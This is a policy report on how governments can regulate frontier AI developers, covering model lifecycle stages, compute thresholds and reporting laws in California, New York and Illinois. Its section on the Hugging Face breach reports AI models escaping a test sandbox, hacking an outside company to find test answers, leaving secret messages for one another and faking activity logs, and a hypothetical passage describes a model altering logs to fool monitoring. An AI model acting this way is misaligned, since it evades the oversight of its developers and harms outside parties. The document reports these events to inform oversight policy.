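# The Powers Governments Hold over Frontier AI Developers

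## What a government can order, and when in a model's life

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Each law defines the group differently, but almost any definition covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments can demand reports from these companies, set conditions for entry to a market, restrict exports, decline to buy from them, invoke emergency powers and levy fines. Some of these powers can stop or change a model before anyone outside the company uses it, while others take effect only after release, when a government may be able to do no more than impose a penalty. To tell the two kinds apart, a reader needs to know something about how a company makes a model and in what order it lets people use it.

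### The stages of a model's life

Before training begins, a developer plans and budgets for the model and buys or rents time on many thousands of specialised chips. No model exists yet that could do harm, so a government order at this stage could stop the whole project, with only contracts to undo. Few legislators have tried to regulate this early. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, would have required developers to write safety and security protocols before they began training, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025) of a later bill. It would also have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to the Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 (2024).

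A government that acts before a model exists has little evidence to go on, because nobody can test the model yet. The 2025 analysis quotes a warning that measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jump.

During the training run, the developer's computers adjust billions of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Evidence of what the model can do also begins to appear during training. In its system card (a document describing a model and its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, Anthropic reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic also saved "snapshots" of the model at various points in the run. A government that halted training would keep the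 model from being finished, but the snapshots would remain, and a thief who had already copied one would still have it. Developers sometimes delay training themselves because of the risk of theft. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company had delayed pre-training, the long first phase of the run, for a recent model to allow for more security.

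Safety testing comes next, though it overlaps with the stages before and after it. Anthropic's staff tested Mythos Preview, as did outside groups, including government organisations, which assessed its skill in cyberattacks, its potential to escape control and its usefulness for weapons. At this stage a government could still prevent any release. But testing can itself do damage. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said its pre-release models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while the company was evaluating their cyber capabilities.

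Then the developer's employees start to work with the model. Anthropic held a 24-hour review to get some assurance that an early version of Mythos Preview would not damage the company's systems before opening it to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. The most concerning behaviours emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. At this stage the company can easily switch a model off, but it cannot easily take back the code the model has written or the research the model has speeded up, some of which may already have gone into its successor.

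From here on, deployment means making a model available, by any route, to people outside the company that trained it. It often begins with a limited preview. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity (in April, according to The Information) and did not sell it generally. The developer knows who each partner is and can revoke access one account at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists such gated access, gradual release and hosted access among the release strategies that different levels of risk may call for.

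Public release through an online service comes next. Millions of people may now use the model, but they send requests to the developer's servers and do not receive the weights. The developer can therefore still withdraw the model, and can do so very quickly. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of a US export order in June 2026. Withdrawal cannot recover what the model has already told users, such as how to break into a piece of software.

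The last stage, which many developers never reach, is releasing the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot shut down their copies, even if a government orders it to. The government can punish the release or forbid people in its territory to use the model, but it cannot undo the release.

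### Why "before deployment" is ambiguous

A power to act "before deployment" may come too late, because a model can be dangerous before it is deployed, and the company may already have been using it for months. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define "internal deployment" as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be available first, and perhaps only, in this way. Here, "internal use" means use inside the company and "deployment" means use outside it.

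Internal use of a model can be as risky as public use. Anthropic itself told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that employees often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may give a model write access to code or let it launch training runs. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician has used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

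California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. California requires the developer to publish a transparency report before deployment, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. But SB 53 (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which means the harm can occur before the report is due. Both states also ask large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither statute defines "extensively", Kwon and Casper note, and a model can move from experiment to daily use so gradually that there is no identifiable point at which extensive use began.

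The EU's AI Act is less clear about models used only inside the company that built them. Article 2(8) leaves research, testing and development outside the Act until a model reaches the market or enters service. Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, exempts some purely internal uses, but adds that general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, "should always be subject" to their obligations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that under the recital, a model counts as already on the market once its developer has built it into a working internal system. The opposing argument is that the Act's scope clause for general-purpose models refers only to "placing on the market", which in ordinary language doesn't cover a company's engineers using its own tool. Kwon and Casper lean towards Apollo's reading but describe the key boundaries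 as untested.

Only the wording of the recital supports Apollo's reading, and a recital helps interpret an article but does not have the same force.

A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model that did not comply with its rules. It defines "deploy" as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition would not apply to a company that broke the bill's other rules but kept the model in-house.

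### Control actions and the five questions

The term "control action" comes from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a method for tracing accidents to failures of control. A controller sends control actions to the thing it controls and receives feedback about its condition. The controller may be an algorithm, a person or an organisation (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024). Here the controller is a government body, and a control action is anything it can do that changes what a developer does, such as an order, a duty, a refusal to buy or a fine. The feedback consists of reports, test results and incident notices.

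*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists four ways a control action can go wrong: the controller fails to act when it should, acts when it need not, acts at the wrong time, or keeps the action up for the wrong length of time. For example, a fine for publishing dangerous weights may be lawful but come at the wrong time. The handbook adds that a control structure "does not assume obedience", so a developer may not comply even when a government has the power to give an order.

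Government powers over frontier AI developers differ in who holds them, what triggers them, what they can compel, how early in a model's life they can apply, and who can review or undo them. The trigger may be a quantity of computation, an incident, a test result, or an official's judgment. The holder may be able to demand a document, a delay, a change to the model, or a shutdown.

The handbook also names two flaws that engineers often find when they draw a control structure. Some controllers lack the feedback to choose a safe action, and some feedback goes to bodies that cannot act on it. Both occur in AI policy. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, had conducted more than 40 evaluations by July 2026. But the center has no legal authority of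 its own to act on a bad result. The congressional bill has the first flaw. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign that a purely internal model exists. Rasser treats evaluation and authority as "two separate problems" and wants Congress to solve both, since officials need a validated finding to justify a remedy and the authority to impose one.

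### Statute, stretched statute and request

Some powers come from a statute that a legislature wrote for AI. Companies can read in advance when officials may use these powers and what limits apply, and a court can hold officials to those terms. The drawback is that legislators must have foreseen the problem and agreed on an answer.

Officials who lack such a statute may stretch an older one, and export control is the main example. Its rules were written for goods and technology that cross borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, can act quickly because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without a public rulemaking. Rozenshtein finds it legally plausible to use this power against a hosted model, but thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely is an "export" at all. Stretching an old statute also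 means using its remedy, which in this case treats people differently according to their nationality rather than what they might do with the model.

A government can make a request of a developer without a statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and the company began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that such a process should not become "the long-term default". After more government testing, a source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described a "green light" for the wide launch. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

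The official was right about the law, but the company still waited. Refusing a government request can be risky. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser whom Rozenshtein cites, the June export order came after Anthropic refused a request to fix or pull a model. Fear of the consequences may not fully explain OpenAI's choice, though. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

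Senior officials can make a request of a developer, and no published rule defines what triggers one. A request can't compel the developer to do anything, but it can come earlier in a model's life than most statutes apply. Review is the weakest point. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that critics described an "informal" licensing regime with no published criteria and no appeal. Requests can also cover more than the public launch. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes one that would keep new models from a foreign government's evaluators.

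### Two weeks before a launch

In a hypothetical case, a San Francisco developer plans to put a model online in two weeks. On Monday morning, an outside tester shows that the model, with its safeguards on, can break into the software that runs hospital networks. The developer's employees, including a team in Dublin, have used the model every day for seven weeks.

California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish a transparency report before launch, but it does not require state approval for the launch itself. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, but this model has not been launched in the EU, unless the work in Dublin already counts as a launch, as Apollo's argument would suggest.

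An official in Washington can ask the Commerce Department's testers to check the finding, if the developer cooperates. BIS might send a letter the same day. Because the model has no public users yet, the letter would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom may be the people best able to repair the model. The official can also call the chief executive and ask for a delay, a repair and a pause in internal use. That request fits the problem best, but the chief executive can decline it. If the developer planned to publish the weights and the chief executive refused, the official would have two weeks to find another power to use.

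## How compute thresholds decide which developers are covered

A law that applies before a model can be tested must be based on something that can be determined before the model exists. Legislators in the European Union and California chose the amount of computation used in training. Each compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a legal duty or presumption applies, and a developer can calculate whether a planned training run will exceed it.

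### Counting the operations

For many large language models, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model weights, and the tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) operations, or roughly 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but well below the 10^26 in California's SB 53.

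A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. Suppose a company books 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The guidelines put an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second, so if the chips average half of that, the run will use about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. It will pass the EU threshold on the third day and the Californian threshold on the twenty-fourth. The company can make this estimate when it signs the contract for the chips.

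The AI Act relies on this kind of planning, so the Commission tells providers to make their estimate before the large pre-training run starts. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%. It should cover all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, so a company that generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. The Commission concedes that this total is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but prefers it for now because companies can calculate it fairly easily.

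### The EU's line and the two-week notice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as one with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, as consolidated in July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. If the estimate made before training exceeds the threshold, the two weeks can begin before training starts. A provider whose estimate falls short must keep tracking the total, because its own later fine-tuning counts towards the same model.

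The duty to notify begins very early in a model's life, but it only requires the company to send a notice, and the company may train the model while officials read it. The guidelines also refer to models trained "with a view to placing the model on the market", so a company that trains a model only for its own engineers may conclude that it owes no notice. Recital 97 leaves the same dispute over internal use open.

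When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to reduce. Filing the argument does not suspend the provider's obligations. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider has a right to be heard.

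The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as covered, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. A provider with new reasons can ask for reassessment six months after designation. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

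### Adding tests of company size

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run intended to use that much computation, but it does not have to notify the state when this happens. Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that also meet a revenue test (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies that meet only the compute test must still provide a basic transparency report and incident reports.

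The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds two higher tiers, for large and very large developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual audits, while very large ones would face continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

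| Tier | Training operations | Company test | Who can fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 | None | Makers of smaller models, unless the Commission designates the model |
| SB 53, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | Makers of smaller models, however capable |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | A well-funded laboratory with few sales |
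| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months | A laboratory with no sales, whatever it spends |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending in 36 months | A heavy spender whose sales have yet to catch up |

Legislators add these tests to spare small companies. All of the company tests count affiliates, so a rich parent cannot avoid them by putting a frontier project in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model above 10^26 and still stay outside California's large tier because it sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act also has a spending test, but a company must meet the revenue test as well, so the same laboratory would fall outside both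 higher tiers.

Amendments made in response to opponents loosened SB 53's revenue test by raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Instead, from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, which will take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

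### What the count misses

Training operations measure the compute used to train a model, but developers have several ways to get better performance from the same amount of training. Many models, for example, give better answers if they compute for longer before replying, which is called inference scaling. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as those above it. Yet none of the regimes compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any obligation to inference.

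This gap is narrower than it looks, because many of the techniques plateau, and a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation. The expense also recurs with every query, which makes the method unattractive for a mass-market product, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The expense matters less to a company that wants a few very good answers for its own research, and regulators may know least about that kind of company.

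*Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes converting unusually heavy inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute. By its figures, inference a thousand times heavier than usual would count as about a hundredfold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could be treated as a 10^26 model. *Inference Scaling* suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation at inference. The conversion would be hard to apply early because a developer can change how much computation it allows per answer long after filing an estimate.

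The EU and California both count training done after the main run toward their compute thresholds, but this training can add a great deal of capability with few operations. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training that teaches a model to use inference well can be extremely efficient. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^24 operations might improve it substantially and still not reach the EU threshold.

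Distillation, or training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's performance, creates a wider gap. The Commission's guidelines let the provider leave the computation that trained the larger "parent" model out of the smaller model's total. If the parent took 3 × 10^26 operations and the smaller model took 6 × 10^24, including those used to generate private data for it with the parent, the smaller model would fall below both thresholds. In California, the parent would still make the company a frontier developer, but the smaller model would probably not need the report required when a frontier model is released.

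The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's released model as a new provider, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

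Finally, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimated several models' training computation from their benchmark scores by comparing them with relatively efficient models. DeepSeek-V2, which took 10^24 operations to train, scored like a model that had taken 4.6 times as many. Some of that difference may be noise, since the method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But as training becomes more efficient, models below a fixed threshold will gain capabilities that only models above it had when legislators set it.

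### How many models cross each line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 operations or more. They came from a dozen developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Epoch could not confidently rule out that another 22 models had reached the same level. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had numerical estimates above 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. The United States Studies Centre estimated that three models met SB 53's combined tests.

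Those counts are now about a year old or more, and forecasters expected them to go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. The number of companies should grow more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can train many models.

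This growth has led France and Germany to seek a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens more models were expected to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

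Raising the compute threshold would bring the category closer to its legal definition, which refers to the most advanced models, but it would also remove models that are no less dangerous than when they first crossed the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but never lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. If someone showed that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help to cause a catastrophe, Congress would have to amend the Act to cover its developer.

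### Testing the model or the company instead

Critics can fairly object that compute thresholds don't measure the dangerous capabilities these laws are meant to address. A capability test would cover dangerous models that are small because they are distilled or efficient, and it would exempt large models that are harmless. The EU can already designate models for regulation based on their capabilities, and the US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified cyber test to select models for voluntary review.

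Capabilities can't be tested until a model is at least partly trained, and by then there are weights to steal. Tests may not reveal everything even a finished model can do, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. Regulators would also have to decide which capabilities matter. The Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely what a general-purpose model must be able to do, though it may use benchmarks in future. A developer can forecast benchmark scores before training, but officials would find that forecast much harder to check than an order for chips.

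Compute figures are not easy to verify. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, companies may not disclose, or even track, exactly how much compute they use, and Epoch AI often has to guess the amount from a model's performance. The advantage of compute thresholds over capability tests depends on whether officials can see the developer's records, such as chip contracts and usage logs.

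A test based on the company could apply even earlier. A law could cover every company that spent more than a certain amount on AI development, whether the money went to pre-training, distillation or inference, and whether or not the company ever released the model. Auditors are used to checking spending. But such a law would miss a small company that fine-tuned somebody else's published weights into something dangerous, and it would cover a big spender whose models were harmless.

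*Beyond Training* treats compute as a "pre-screen" that picks out models for closer attention while they are still in training, and this is the most defensible way to use it. Officials would then need capability tests to decide what to do about a particular model, and a spending test would help them find companies that keep their most powerful models in-house.

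## Reporting and disclosure duties

In the United States, a developer that crosses a compute threshold mostly takes on reporting and disclosure duties. It must publish an account of how it manages risk and report certain accidents to a state office. In December 2026, California's law was in force, and New York's and Illinois's were weeks from taking effect. The federal government had tried its own reporting duty but dropped it before any of the three state laws passed.

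### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe its training plans and the security around them, state who held the model weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

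Officials could therefore learn about a training run before it began, but the order gave them no power to stop it. BIS ran a trial survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on any qualifying run planned for the next six months, and to answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

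Biden created the federal reporting duty by executive order, so his successor could end it by signing another. A state statute remains in force until the legislature repeals it, Congress preempts it, or a court strikes it down.

### What the three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law sets no standard for any of this, as the California Assembly analysis notes, but the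 company must comply with what it has written.

A developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so it can wait until launch. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state to what extent outsiders took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement, and the company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

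Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they name, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original text with one that copies most of California's wording. It applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so it covers a San Francisco company with users in Manhattan. New York also created an office to receive the reports, which can write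 rules and consider further reporting requirements.

Illinois followed on 6 July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The act delays the framework and the first audits until 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and can see the unredacted documents. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report.

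| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
| Published framework | From the start | From the start | From 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
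| Internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or on the developer's own schedule | Quarterly, or on an agreed schedule | Quarterly, or on an agreed schedule |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

The incident deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and a company might investigate for weeks before concluding that it has discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

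### One report's path

Engineers in San Francisco might find on 1 March that a model in daily internal use has been altering its logs to fool the company's monitoring software. If they conclude that this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the company must report the incident by 16 March.

The company files the report through a portal described on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The company does not have to attach the logs.

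The office must review the report, but SB 53 requires no further action on it. The office or the state's Attorney General may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering trade secrets and security. The public can't get it through a records request, but from 2027 they will see anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report. SB 53 gives the office no power to question the engineers, inspect the model or order a repair.

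The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, but only over a violation, such as a missing report or a false statement about risk. A company that reports an alarming incident on time and has followed its own framework has not committed a violation. The penalty clauses in all three states cover only large frontier developers. A company below the revenue threshold must still report incidents, but these clauses set no penalty if it fails to do so.

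The internal-use summaries may be shared less widely than the incident reports. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports, but their sharing clauses, unlike New York's, don't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find the restrictions confusing because internal-use assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security threats, on which the federal government would usually take the lead.

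### Why no recipient can hold a release

Under the New York and Illinois laws, from January 2027 no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid towards the cost of administering the law. This clause looks like a power to stop a model, and read literally, it prohibits even training without the statement and payment.

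The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people. Neither law sets a safety test for accepting it. If a developer fails to file, officials can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company in the class. New York's office can demand more information in the statement, which may make it more useful, but turning it into an approval would probably take new legislation.

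California has no equivalent filing, and none of the three laws lets the office that receives a report delay a launch, even if the report describes a plainly dangerous model. In November 2026, a California state report recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting and an emergency shutdown power, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to enact these proposals.

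### The Hugging Face breach

SB 53 had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what happened. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that linked their isolated test environment to the outside. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

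Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in all three states. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights is reportable under the first category only if somebody is hurt as a result.

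The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED takes the evaluation clause to exclude OpenAI's test. The statute's wording favours Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, that the clause doesn't cover the test because the test was meant to elicit hacking skill, not deception or an attack on a real company.

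In July, Arnold and Llerena did not know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. An investigation published in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. The deception condition therefore looks easier to meet than it did when Snow testified. The last condition is still hard to meet because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

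A mandatory report might not have helped much. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how strong the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether there had been earlier warnings. SB 53 requires none of this information. OpenAI's voluntary account already contained more than the state's form collects. METR and Redwood learned more because OpenAI gave them access, but they agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and to leave the company's safeguards out of their investigation.

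It's hard to tell how well companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't count how many the state received in 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the hack has been the clearest move towards enforcement. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, Bonta could ask whether the company had followed its own framework, because failing to do so is a separate violation.

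Some opponents of stricter rules changed their position after the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom has since signed two laws to increase the supply of outside checkers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

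### Whether disclosure changes behaviour beforehand

A reporting law may still affect a model before release if it makes companies keep their promises. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework. If a developer has promised in its framework not to use a model above a certain level of hacking skill internally until it has secured the weights, it breaks the law on the first day it uses such a model without securing them, which could be months before launch.

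SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the Attorney General and have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. An employee could therefore alert the state to a broken promise about a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their directors every quarter.

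There is some evidence that companies act on their own safety thresholds, even for internal use of a model. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). Published frameworks are meant to produce this behaviour. But OpenAI had such a framework before SB 53 existed, and it had just been through the Hugging Face breach, so it is unknown how much the threat of a penalty contributed to the pause.

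The company writes its own promise and can rewrite it, which weakens this approach. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so SB 53 appears to let a company relax a limit and use the model before explaining the change. Enforceable promises also give lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 did not prevent this, though competition may explain it better than fear of a civil penalty.

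The internal-use summaries have a similar problem. A developer must summarise "any assessment" it makes, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind, without minimum requirements for the assessment, gives companies an incentive to assess less. Illinois's auditors may help from 2028, because they will check whether a company has complied with its framework and assess its internal controls, but they will not decide whether the framework was strict enough.

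In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 more modestly, as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the risks are still uncertain. They want California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach suggests that the law is weak even at gathering information. The legislature learned about the breach from OpenAI's public disclosure, and the state's position was that the company had not been required to report it to the state.

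### The federal effort to override state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states.

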